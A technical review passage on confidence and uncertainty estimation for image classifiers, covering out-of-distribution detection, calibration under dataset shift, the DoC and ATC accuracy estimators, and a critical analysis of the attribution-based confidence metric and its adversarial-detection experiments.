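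Across 54 models, Li and colleagues found that the AUROC of maximum softmax probability (MSP) generally rose with ImageNet accuracy. Above roughly 75% accuracy, this relationship weakened and the choice of pre-training data mattered more. Some of the best results should be interpreted cautiously, because several of the models behind them were trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its images. Their training data therefore already included the supposedly unknown classes.

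More recent models continue the trend. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies a label-free version of the Mahalanobis score to features from DINOv3, the successor of DINOv2. The average AUROC over nine pairs of datasets was 0.984 with the small model and 0.994 with the large one. On the hardest pair, it rose from 0.864 to 0.970. These are small, long-established datasets such as CIFAR-10, SVHN and a collection of celebrity faces, and most of the pairs were already almost solved.

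*Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* (2026) still uses MSP as the detection score for all three of the methods it compares for training a last layer on a frozen DINOv3 model. The proposed method improved detection, but on CIFAR-100 it had a higher (worse) average negative log-likelihood on in-distribution images than either alternative.

In *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (September 2026), Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues introduced a harder test, using unfamiliar images from ImageNet's own validation set. Earlier annotators had found 2,597 images there that they couldn't assign to any of the 1,000 classes. The team examined each one and kept 655 that clearly showed something else, such as a Denison barb (a fish) labelled "electric ray". More than half of the 655 showed something closely related to the labelled class, such as a different breed or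 a similar instrument.

These images went through the same collection process as the familiar ones, so a detector can't rely on differences in style or image quality, as it might when the unfamiliar images come from another dataset. Each unfamiliar image had also already misled the people who labelled ImageNet. The results therefore show how well detectors handle images that are easily mistaken for familiar ones, and would underestimate their performance on ordinary unfamiliar images.

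Rozumnyi and colleagues ran 21 detectors on eight classifiers. The best combination, a variant of the Mahalanobis score on DINOv3 with seven billion parameters, had an FPR95 of 64.4%. The best detector for a ResNet-50 had an FPR95 of 80.2%. Variants of the Mahalanobis score came first for six of the eight classifiers, but the leads they report are small. They were 2.1 percentage points for the ResNet-50 and 2.8 for DINOv3, or about 14 and 18 of the 655 images.

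They also tested eight vision-language models, which learn from pictures and captions together. CLIP is the best-known family. These models turn images and text into vectors that point in similar directions when their meanings are similar. An operator can classify an image by comparing its vector with those of the class names, without training on labelled examples. The similarities serve as logits, and MCM, the standard confidence score for these models, applies MSP to them. *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes MCM as the pioneering method for this use.

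MCM has the same weakness as ordinary MSP, because it depends only on the differences between similarities. Rozumnyi and colleagues divide each similarity by 0.01 before the softmax, so a class name with a similarity of 0.25 beats one with 0.20 by five logits. If the other names have lower similarities, the confidence is about 0.99. Similarities of 0.15 and 0.10 would give the same confidence, even though neither name then fits the image well. The best of seven logit-based scores for one of the models still accepted 87.0% of the new images at the 95% threshold.

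Vision-language models allow a fix that ordinary classifiers do not, because an operator can add names for things outside the known classes. The NegLabel method adds a long list of these names to the denominator of the softmax and scores an image by the known names' share of the total. If the known names contribute 100 and the added names 300, the score is 0.25, even if one known name scores far above the other known names. This comes closer to measuring whether the image belongs to any known class, but it depends on the list containing something similar to the image. Rozumnyi and colleagues included methods of this type in their tests, and no combination of model and detector brought FPR95 below 51%.

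## Average confidence and accuracy as data shift

Under covariate shift, a classifier can still be right about images that look unfamiliar. Ideally, its confidence would fall exactly as far as its accuracy. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado et al., 2019) tested this on a large scale by taking labeled test sets, altering the inputs more strongly at each step, and comparing confidence with accuracy.

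### The 2019 benchmark

The benchmark compared plain MSP with six methods meant to improve on it:

- Temperature scaling, with the temperature chosen on unaltered validation data.
- Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network many times with randomly chosen units switched off and averages the predictions.
- Ensembles of ten networks that start training from different random weights, again with averaged predictions.
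- Stochastic variational inference (SVI), which learns a range of plausible values for each weight and averages over draws from those ranges.
- Dropout and SVI in the last layer only, which cost less to run.

In the simplest test, researchers rotated MNIST digits or slid them sideways by increasing amounts. Accuracy fell by similar amounts for all the methods, but their Brier scores (the squared error between the predicted probabilities and the true label) differed more. SVI had the lowest accuracy on upright digits but the best Brier score under strong shift, because it gave fewer confident wrong answers. Temperature scaling did worse than nearly every method except plain MSP.

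Ovadia and colleagues applied 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and fog, to the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets at five levels of severity, producing 80 corrupted versions of each. Accuracy and calibration both worsened as severity rose, for every method they tested. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) across the 80 versions. An upper quartile of 0.288 means the ECE was at least that high on a quarter of them.

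| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain MSP | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling improved on plain MSP throughout but left large errors on the worst images. This is expected, because a temperature chosen on clean images corrects only the overconfidence measured on those images. The ensemble's advantage was greatest on badly damaged images. On CIFAR-10, its median was slightly worse than dropout's, but its upper quartile was much better.

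Averaging an ensemble's predictions lowers confidence wherever its members disagree. If one network gives "cat" 0.9 and another gives "dog" 0.9, their average is about 0.5 for each. Greater size doesn't explain the benefit, because networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or strong shift. Ensembles of five networks achieved most of the gain.

Ensembles were slightly worse calibrated than the plain network on a dataset of advertisement clicks, where the shift replaced categories with random ones. Their median ECE was 0.100, against 0.097 for the plain network and 0.085 for dropout. Temperature scaling also made calibration worse, with an ECE of 0.113. In a test with DNA sequences from 10 known and 60 unknown classes of bacteria, ensembles did best, but fewer than 65% of their predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9 were correct.

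### What newer networks have changed

Later work has reproduced the main results on the same kind of data. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) closely matched the 2019 figures for single networks, dropout and ensembles on clean and corrupted CIFAR-10, although it used smaller ensembles and shorter training. In *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), ensembles performed best among methods that average over several sets of weights, at every severity of corruption on CIFAR-100.

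Synthetic corruptions may poorly represent the changes that happen in practice, so Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models for eight tasks with real shifts, such as new mammography scanners, different tissue stains and wildlife cameras in new places. Ensembles again improved calibration, as did starting from a foundation model, a network that has already learned general features from a very large dataset. Calibration was best when the ensemble members started from foundation models and each was temperature-scaled before averaging.

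For single networks, Roschewitz and colleagues improved calibration on shifted images by adding photographs of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the data used for choosing the temperature. This often worsened calibration on familiar images, probably because the textures raise the temperature, which lowers confidence on every image. With ensembles, adding the textures often made calibration worse, perhaps because averaging had already lowered confidence enough.

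Pre-training seems to matter a great deal for calibration on corrupted data. *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (2026) reports that ensembles trained from scratch had an ECE above 16% on corrupted CIFAR-100. Ensembles of pre-trained vision transformers stayed near 1–2% on corrupted ImageNet, where a single transformer's ECE rose from 4% to 10%. The two tests used different datasets and network designs, so the gap between them can't all be attributed to pre-training.

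In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that three newer ImageNet models, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, were underconfident on clean images. ConvNeXt was more accurate than an older vision transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but less well calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094 against 0.038. As corruption grew stronger, the newer models lost accuracy but their ECE fell. The older models followed the 2019 pattern of rising ECE.

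Corruption can bring an underconfident network closer to calibration because it lowers accuracy faster than confidence. For example, if corruption lowers a network's accuracy from 86% to 70% and its average confidence from 77% to 69%, the gap shrinks from nine points to one. The same drops would move an overconfident network further from calibration.

Temperature scaling on clean images removes the initial underconfidence and the accidental protection it gave. For EVA, scaling raised the ECE by 0.018 at severity level 4 and by 0.034 at level 5. The protection also depended on the kind of image. When Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned networks on photographs of skin lesions and corrupted the test images, calibration error again rose with classification error, including for ConvNeXt and BEiT. They attribute the earlier robustness to pre-training on large amounts of similar data.

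### Difference of confidences

A hospital that wants to use a classifier from elsewhere may have thousands of scans but no labels for them. If the classifier were calibrated on these scans, its average confidence would equal its accuracy, so the simplest estimate of its accuracy is its average confidence. This estimate is usually too high for older networks because, as the 2019 results show, they are already overconfident and become more so under shift.

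Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, proposed the difference of confidences (DoC) as a correction. It has a simple version that works as follows:

1. Measure accuracy and average confidence on labelled data from the original distribution.
2. Measure average confidence on the new, unlabelled data.
3. Subtract the second average from the first. The result is the DoC.
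4. Subtract the DoC from the original accuracy.

Suppose accuracy was 0.76 and average confidence 0.80 on the original data, and average confidence is 0.65 on the new data. The DoC is 0.15 and the estimated accuracy is 0.61, while average confidence alone would have given 0.65. The same calculation can be written as

estimated accuracy = new confidence − (original confidence − original accuracy)

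The term in brackets is the classifier's overconfidence on the original data. So the simple version assumes that overconfidence stays constant, although Ovadia and colleagues had found that it tends to grow.

The full version estimates from data how much accuracy is lost for a given DoC. Guillory and colleagues corrupted labelled images in many ways, recorded the DoC and the true loss of accuracy each time, and fitted a straight line to the results. If the line predicts 1.4 points of lost accuracy for each point of DoC, the example's DoC of 0.15 becomes a predicted loss of 0.21, and the accuracy estimate falls to 0.55.

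"Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions" tested ways to estimate the accuracy of twelve ImageNet classifiers on new photographs, video frames, sketches and other artistic renditions. Assuming no change in accuracy gave an average error of 23 percentage points. Using average confidence reduced the error to 9.2 points, the simple difference of confidences (DoC) to 7.2 and the fitted DoC to 5.0. The fitted version needed labels only for the original images and their corrupted copies. Its errors on sketches and renditions were still larger than those of average confidence on ordinary photographs.

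DoC did far worse on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. Accuracy there averaged 87 points lower than on the original images, and the fitted DoC's prediction was off by 38.9 points. Fitting the line on natural shifts instead of corruptions reduced the error to 29.3 points. Selecting images that a classifier gets wrong can lower accuracy greatly without a matching fall in confidence, which leaves DoC little signal for predicting the drop.

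A relationship fitted on one kind of shift can work poorly on another, as happened with the Fréchet distance, which compares the average and spread of a network's features on two datasets. When Guillory and colleagues fitted a line to this distance on some corruptions and tested it on others, the average error was 3.9 points, the same as for DoC. On natural shifts the error was 11.3 points, worse than for average confidence without any fitting.

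### Average thresholded confidence

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, replaced the average with a count. Their method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), uses labelled data from the original distribution to find a threshold t such that

share of original inputs with a score below t = share of original answers that are wrong

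The estimated error on new data is then the share of new inputs that score below t. The score can be MSP or negative entropy.

If a classifier gets two of ten labelled images wrong, ATC picks a threshold that leaves two of the ten confidence scores below it. With scores of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.88, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60, a threshold of 0.75 works. If four of ten new images then score below 0.75, the estimated accuracy is 60%. The threshold would be the same if the two errors were the images at 0.99 and 0.97, because ATC uses the number of errors on the original data and not which images they were.

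Garg and colleagues compared the methods after temperature scaling. The table gives average errors in percentage points for a DenseNet, a 121-layer image network. DoC is the simple version, and ATC uses entropy. Natural shifts come from how people collected the images. In Living-17, a "new subpopulation" belongs to a known class but was missing from that class's training images, as a new breed of dog might be.

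| Shift | Average confidence | DoC | ATC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 11.9 | 11.1 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet, corruptions | 8.5 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| Living-17, known subpopulations | 10.5 | 10.1 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, new subpopulations | 26.1 | 25.7 | 11.4 |

ATC was clearly the most accurate method in these tests, though the choice of score could matter. The version with MSP had an error of 2.5 points on corrupted ImageNet and 2.2 on the natural shifts. New subpopulations were hard for every method. In a separate Living-17 test, giving DoC a line fitted on labelled data from known subpopulations reduced its error on new ones from 24.4 to 13.3 points, while ATC had an error of 10.2 without any fitting.

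All three estimators remain in use as baselines, for example in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) and, for radar signals, in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026). Newer methods often add other information. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) also uses how widely the predictions spread over the classes. If a network confidently labels nearly every corrupted photograph "dog", its average confidence is high, but the low spread suggests a problem. The combined measure outperformed confidence alone under shift, though it could raise a false alarm if a new dataset really does consist mostly of dogs.

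### Why no estimator works for every shift

Garg and colleagues prove that estimating accuracy from unlabelled data always requires an assumption. Unlabelled data show which inputs occur and how often, but accuracy also depends on how those inputs relate to labels, and that relationship may change under shift. They show that if nothing is known about the classifier or the shift, accuracy on the new data can be determined only when the original data and the new inputs are together consistent with just one relationship between inputs and labels.

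They illustrate the result with two bell curves, but a medical example shows the same thing with simpler numbers. A classifier calls a scan diseased whenever it contains a shadow. In the original data, half the scans are diseased, and shadows appear on 90% of the diseased scans and 30% of the healthy ones. The classifier therefore labels 90% of the diseased scans and 70% of the healthy ones correctly, for an overall accuracy of 80%.

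At a new hospital, 84% of scans have a shadow. One possible cause is label shift, with 90% of patients ill but the disease looking the same as before. The share of scans with a shadow would then be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 84%, as observed, and the classifier's accuracy would be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 88%.

The hospital may instead see more shadows for some other reason, while 75% of scans with a shadow are still diseased and 87.5% of those without one are still healthy, as in the original data. Under this form of covariate shift, accuracy is 0.84 × 0.75 + 0.16 × 0.875, or 77%. The unlabelled scans and the classifier's confidence scores are identical in both cases, so a method that correctly returns 88% in the first case must be wrong in the second.

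No amount of extra unlabelled scans would help the hospital. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), most estimators assume that the probability of each label for a given input stays the same, as in the second case. That assumption may be reasonable for a new camera, but not for a hospital with sicker patients.

ATC can also fail. Garg and colleagues analysed a small two-class problem with one reliable feature and one misleading feature that is correlated with the correct label. ATC estimated accuracy correctly when only the strength of that correlation changed, but overestimated it when the reliable feature covered a narrower range in the new data.

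Labels from the new distribution remove the ambiguity. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches this conclusion for a related task, in which a classifier returns a set of possible labels that should contain the true one at a chosen rate for every class. If the shift is unrestricted, it is possible to check whether the sets meet that rate with a labelled sample, but not with unlabelled inputs alone. The number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes about four times as many labels.

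### Tracking a dataset and judging an input

An estimator can work well for a family of shifts, with a plot of average confidence against accuracy giving an almost straight line, even if the score doesn't identify the wrong answers. Suppose there are five levels of shift with 100 inputs each, and every input at a level receives a confidence equal to the accuracy at that level. Right and wrong answers at the same level then have the same confidence, so the score can't separate them.

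| Level | Confidence of every input | Right answers | Wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 | 90 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 70 | 30 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 30 | 70 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 10 | 90 |

Average confidence equals accuracy at every level, so the correlation between them is 1. DoC, with level 1 as the original data, also gives the exact accuracy at every level, and the classifier is perfectly calibrated. Within each level, however, right and wrong answers have the same score, so the AUROC for detecting errors is 0.5 and no threshold does better than guessing.

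Pooling the levels makes the score look much better. The pooled set has 250 right and 250 wrong answers, which form 62,500 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 47,000 of them, and 8,500 are ties, which count as half. The AUROC is (47,000 + 4,250) / 62,500, or 0.82. All of the improvement over 0.5 comes from pairs of answers from different levels.

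The difference is clearer if the scores for right and wrong answers at each level are 0.05 apart, in either direction, while the level's average stays the same. At level 1, for instance, right answers could get 0.895 and wrong ones 0.945, which still averages 0.90.

| Scores within each level | Correlation across levels | AUROC within each level | Pooled AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers higher | 1 | 1 | 0.89 |
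| All equal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.82 |
| Wrong answers higher | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |

The same perfect correlation can therefore occur with an ideal error detector, a useless one, or one that, within each dataset, always gives wrong answers higher confidence than correct ones. Even the last has a pooled AUROC of 0.75, which many readers would consider moderately good.

The pooled figure is meaningful if an operator receives a mixture of all five levels. A threshold of 0.6 then accepts levels 1 and 2, the less damaged batches, and raises accuracy from 50% to 80%. But an operator whose scanner always produces level 3 images gains nothing from the score, because any threshold accepts all of those images or none.

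A strong correlation across a few levels is also easy to obtain. In this example, the level number has a correlation of −1 with accuracy, and so would any measurement of the images that changes steadily with the damage. Kalita and Singh make the related point that a correlation with robustness is not sufficient. The same caution applies to plots of attribution-based confidence (ABC) on rotated MNIST digits.

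Guillory and colleagues distinguish accuracy estimation, which concerns a whole test set, from calibration, which they say concerns individual predictions. Neither guarantees that confidence scores rank individual predictions usefully. To check the ranking, a tester has to compute the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones at each level of shift.

A classifier's confidence scores can separate its right answers from its wrong ones even when its average confidence doesn't track accuracy. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of one dataset, with a confidence of 0.61 for each right answer and 0.51 for each wrong one. On a second dataset it is right on only 10%, with confidences of 0.69 and 0.59. A threshold of 0.60 separates right answers from wrong ones in both datasets, but the average confidence is 0.60 in each, despite the drop in accuracy.

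## The attribution-based confidence metric of 2019

Most attempts to improve on softmax confidence need something besides the trained network. Temperature scaling needs labelled validation data, ensembles need several training runs, and scores based on distances in feature space need the training images. An operator who receives a network from a supplier may have none of these, for instance because privacy or security rules keep the data with the supplier. *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks* (Jha, Raj and colleagues, NeurIPS 2019) proposed the attribution-based confidence (ABC) metric, which needs only the network and the input. The paper suggested that medical or autonomous systems could use such a score to decide when to override their network.

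ABC alters the input in many ways and counts how often the network's label stays the same. A photograph has so many values that most random changes will miss whatever made the network choose its label, so ABC mainly alters the features that contributed most to the label. Jha and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a yawl, a small sailing boat. The network still labels it "yawl" after they black out the pixels with the top 0.2% of attributions, and even the top 4%. When a banana patch changes the label to "banana", blacking out the pixels with the highest attributions often restores "yawl". They expect most wrong labels to change this easily, because they think such labels often depend on a small set of influential features.

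### Attributions by Integrated Gradients

The attributions come mainly from Integrated Gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. It measures each feature's contribution relative to a baseline, an input meant to contain no information. The usual baseline for photographs is a black image.

The gradient at the input would be a simpler measure, but it can be zero for a feature that matters. Once a feature has pushed the output as high as it will go, a slight change in the feature has no effect. Integrated Gradients instead averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, then multiplies the average by the feature's distance from the baseline:

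A_j(x) = (x_j − x′_j) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_j dα

F is the network's output for one class, and α runs from 0 at the baseline x′ to 1 at the input x. The attributions of all features add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues approximate the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

### The algorithm

Jha and colleagues set the baseline to zero and compute ABC as follows:

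1. Record the network's label for the input x.
2. Compute the attribution A_j of every feature for that label.
3. Give each feature the probability P_j = |A_j/x_j| / Σₖ |Aₖ/xₖ|.
4. Make S copies of the input, choosing features with these probabilities and resetting the chosen ones to the baseline.
5. Report the share of the S copies that keep the original label.

The published paper gives no value for S and doesn't say how many features each copy resets. Resetting a single value would almost never change the label of an ImageNet photograph, so the image experiments presumably reset many at once, as the yawl illustration does. *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Raj, 2020), a dissertation by one of ABC's authors, omits the absolute values from step 3. A feature that counts against the label would then have a negative probability, so the published formula is the one to use.

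Two linear examples show how the metric works. Each network has two classes and three features, a, b and c, and chooses the first class when the logit margin is positive. The gradient of a linear margin is the same everywhere, so A_j is feature j's weight times its value, and A_j/x_j is the weight. Each copy of the input has one feature reset to 0.

| | First network | Second network |
| --- | --- | --- |
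| Score | 2a + 0.5b + 0.5c − 4 | a + b + c − 1.5 |
| Input (a, b, c) | (3, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Margin | 3 | 1.5 |
| MSP | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Attributions | 6, 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Chance of resetting each feature | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Score after resetting a, b or c | −3, 2.5, 2.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| ABC | 1/3 | 1 |

In the first network, only resetting feature a changes the label, but the algorithm chooses a two times in three. In the second, no single reset changes the label. ABC is therefore higher for the second answer, although that answer's margin is half as large. This is useful if a is a sticker that an attacker has placed on the scene, but it is a mistake if the right answer depends on one small detail, such as the thin line on an X-ray that shows a fracture.

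ABC is a share of altered copies, and nothing in the algorithm ties that share to accuracy, so an ABC of 1/3 doesn't mean that the answer has a one-in-three chance of being right. The share is also an estimate, with a standard deviation of about 0.05 when there are 100 copies and the true value is 1/3. The teaching slides *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks* suggest a sequential test that stops making copies once the result is clear enough, which saves computation on easy cases.

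The algorithm does not use the training data, so an input far from every training example can still get a perfect score. Moving the second network's input from (1, 1, 1) to (100, 100, 100) raises the margin to 298.5, but ABC remains 1. ABC can detect an unfamiliar input only if the network's label for it changes easily.

### Theorem 1

Jha and colleagues justify dividing each attribution by the feature's value with a theorem. It states that the output's sensitivity to a feature x_j, close to the input, is approximately A_j/x_j. The proof has three steps:

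1. By completeness, a small change to the input changes the output by the total change in the attributions. They conclude that the sensitivity to x_j is ∂A_j/∂x_j.
2. With a baseline of zero, the product rule splits this derivative into two terms: ∂A_j/∂x_j = ∫ ∂F/∂x_j dα + x_j · ∂/∂x_j (∫ ∂F/∂x_j dα).
3. The first term equals A_j/x_j. They drop the second, which contains the second derivative of the output.

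The result is exact for a linear network, where the second derivative is zero, but it can fail badly for a nonlinear one. An example is the function min(x, 1), which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. Sundararajan and colleagues use the same function, written differently, to show a flaw in plain gradients. At x = 2 the attribution is 1, because the function has risen by 1 from the baseline, so A/x is 0.5. The true sensitivity is 0. The term that the proof drops is −0.5, equal in magnitude to the one it keeps.

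The first step also introduces an error. If the output is the product of two features, a and b, Integrated Gradients gives each an attribution of ab/2. Dividing by a gives b/2, but the output's sensitivity to a is b. The third step doesn't cause this error, because the second derivative with respect to a is zero. The missing half is the change in b's attribution when a changes. The error doesn't affect the sampling in this case, because both values are too small by the same factor, which cancels in the probabilities.

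A NeurIPS reviewer of *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks* (2019) raised the problem with flat functions. Integrated Gradients is popular because it can give a high attribution to a feature whose gradient is zero, so using it to estimate the gradient is odd. In their published response, the authors wrote that the attribution of such a feature also levels off, but at a value above zero, and that they approximate its rate of change with a straight line. This describes the approximation but does not bound its error. The reviewer was still unsure that dropping the term was justified, but thought the method didn't need the theorem. Most people would accept that changing unimportant features rarely changes the output, if the measure of importance is good.

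That defence is reasonable, because the algorithm resets a feature all the way to the baseline, whereas the theorem is about small changes. For min(x, 1) at x = 2, resetting x to a baseline of 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. The attribution is 1, which matches this drop, but the gradient is 0.

If the effect of a full reset is what matters, the algorithm should choose features in proportion to A_j, not A_j/x_j. Suppose the score is 10a + 2b − 1, with a nearly black pixel a = 0.01 and a bright pixel b = 1. The score is then 1.1, and the attributions are 0.1 and 2. Resetting a leaves the score at 1.0, while resetting b lowers it to −0.9 and changes the label. Dividing by the pixel values turns the attributions into 10 and 2, so the algorithm chooses a, which has almost no room to change, five times in six, and ABC is 0.83. If it chose in proportion to A_j, it would pick b 95% of the time and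 ABC would be 0.05.

### Black pixels and a black baseline

A black pixel has x_j = 0, so its attribution is zero however the network uses it. A_j/x_j is then 0 divided by 0, and the algorithm needs an extra rule for such pixels. No rule can make them affect the score, because resetting a black pixel to black doesn't change the image. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, gives the example of a black camera, whose pixels can't receive any attribution even when they are the reason for the label.

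This matters for MNIST, where digits are white strokes on a black background. A 3 and an 8 differ mainly in two gaps on the left side, which are black in a 3. ABC can erase strokes from an 8 until it looks like a 3, but it cannot fill the gaps in a 3. It may therefore detect that the label "8" is fragile but miss the same fragility in the label "3".

*Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) points out that other constant baselines have the same problem with their own colour. It introduces expected gradients, which use a whole dataset as the baseline so that no colour is automatically unimportant. A NeurIPS reviewer suggested a similar fix for ABC using DeepSHAP, which also measures contributions against a baseline but averages them over several reference inputs. ABC's main attraction is that it needs no data, but with either fix an operator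 would have to obtain suitable reference images or use random ones, an option Jha and colleagues mention.

Altered copies also look unlike real photographs. Sundararajan and colleagues warn, in discussing how to test attribution methods, that changing pixels can lower a network's output just because the network wasn't trained on such images. Likewise, when a label changes after a reset in ABC, it may have depended on the missing pixels, or it may have changed because the photograph is now full of black dots.

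### Masking experiments before ABC

The clearest numbers come from *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples*, a March 2019 workshop paper that led to ABC. Jha, Raj and colleagues (2019) used a simpler test without random sampling. They ranked the features with positive attributions, blacked out increasing numbers of the top ones, and noted when the label changed. The table gives the share of images whose label had changed at the largest masks they report.

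| Images | MNIST, top 20% masked | ImageNet, top 0.4% masked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 19% | 33% |
| FGSM | 72% | 71–76% |
| PGD | 68% | 71% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 53% | 97% |
| DeepFool | 67% | 95% |

Masking clearly changed the labels of attacked images more often than those of unaltered ones. But a detector that rejected every image whose label changed would also reject a third of the unaltered ImageNet photographs. With a mask of 0.1%, it would still reject 18% of them.

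Images made with the Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool attacks were the easiest to detect on ImageNet. By default, both attacks stop just beyond the boundary between two labels, where almost any disturbance can push the image back across it. Detecting these images is therefore only weak evidence that attributions are needed.

Results in Raj's dissertation support this doubt. A separate project took 10,000 ImageNet images attacked with DeepFool and sampled random points at a fixed distance around each one, without using attributions. This recovered the correct label for 93.4% of images with one network and 96.6% with another. Random changes might not work as well against attacks that go further past the decision boundary, but these results show that tests of ABC should compare attribution-guided resets with random ones. The published paper doesn't include that comparison.

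The March paper also tested patches on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with InceptionV3, a standard image network. Banana and toaster patches were designed to make the network give those labels. LaVAN, another patch attack, added a 50-by-50-pixel square designed to produce the label "baseball". Jha and colleagues then masked the top 0.4% of pixels in the images that had fooled the network.

| Patch | Successful attacks out of 1,000 | Share whose label changed after masking |
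| --- | --- | --- |
| Banana | 347 | 99.7% |
| Toaster | 376 | 98.1% |
| Baseball (LaVAN) | 747 | 99.2% |

The test works especially well on patches. All the pixels that produce the wrong label lie in one small region, so the highest attributions do too, and a small mask removes much of the attack. The same mask also changes the labels of 33% of unaltered images, so an operator can't get the 99% result without many false alarms. The banana and toaster patches were also fairly weak, with attack success rates near 35%.

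### Tests of ABC itself

In the published version, Jha and colleagues mostly report attribution-based confidence (ABC) as cumulative curves, which show the share of a dataset that scores below each value. They test two kinds of input.

The first tests use networks trained on MNIST and inputs from outside its distribution. As the researchers rotated digits from 0 to 50 degrees, accuracy and average ABC both fell. They also tested digits rotated by any angle and placed on a black-and-white background image. These scored lower than ordinary digits, and three selected examples suggest that images more confusing to a person have lower ABC. The rotation plot gives only averages, so it doesn't show how well ABC ranks answers at a given angle. Full rotation can also make the correct label ambiguous, because an upside-down 6 looks like a 9.

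Two other datasets contained no digits. FashionMNIST consists of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and notMNIST of letters in many typefaces. Only 19% of the clothing images and 26% of the letters had an ABC above 0.85, compared with 70% of MNIST digits.

Attributions from DeepSHAP gave slightly better results on these two datasets than Integrated Gradients, which did better than plain gradients. This suggests that the quality of the attributions affects the score, though the comparison doesn't include a number for the size of the difference.

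The remaining tests use adversarial inputs. On MNIST, ABC was lower for digits attacked with FGSM and PGD than for the originals. On ImageNet, it was also lower for images attacked with FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. In tests of the banana, toaster and LaVAN patches, again on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, most attacked images had a low ABC. All seven attacks were non-adaptive.

Jha and colleagues don't report the settings of the digital attacks, including the perturbation budgets and the value of κ, the target margin in the Carlini-Wagner attack. A consistency score can easily detect the attack at κ = 0, but with a larger κ the wrong label might survive many of the resets. The curves therefore can't be extended to stronger versions of the same attacks.

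### From one threshold to error rates

Readers can calculate error rates only from the figures for 0.85. A detector that rejects every input with an ABC of 0.85 or lower would flag 81% of the clothing and 74% of the letters, but also 30% of genuine digits.

Those alarms are less useful when unfamiliar inputs are rare. If 1% of 10,000 inputs are pictures of clothing and the rest are digits, the detector correctly flags 81 of the 100 clothing pictures and wrongly flags 2,970 of the 9,900 digits. Fewer than 3% of its 3,051 alarms are correct.

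| Share of inputs that are clothing | Right alarms per 10,000 inputs | False alarms per 10,000 inputs | Share of alarms that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 81 | 2,970 | 2.7% |
| 10% | 810 | 2,700 | 23% |
| 50% | 4,050 | 1,500 | 73% |

With letters instead of clothing, the figure in the first row would be 2.4%. If 1% of all inputs are clothing, the detector does reduce that share to 0.27% among the inputs it accepts. An operator who can cheaply have a person review three in ten inputs might find this acceptable, but one who expects alarms to indicate real problems would soon learn to ignore them.

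A different threshold might work better. AUROC would summarise performance across all thresholds, but the results at the single published threshold give only a wide range for it. For clothing, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen digit scores higher than a randomly chosen picture of clothing. There is a 0.70 × 0.81 = 57% chance that the digit scores above 0.85 and the clothing doesn't, and a 0.30 × 0.19 = 6% chance of the reverse. In the remaining pairs, both images are on the same side of the threshold and either could have the higher score. The AUROC is therefore between 0.57 and 0.94 for clothing and, by the same reasoning, between 0.52 and 0.92 for letters.

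Hendrycks and Gimpel reported an AUROC of 0.85 for MSP on typeface characters, using a different digit network. That result falls within the range for letters. The published numbers don't show whether ABC is better or worse than the score it was meant to replace.

### What the authors promised and what reviewers asked for

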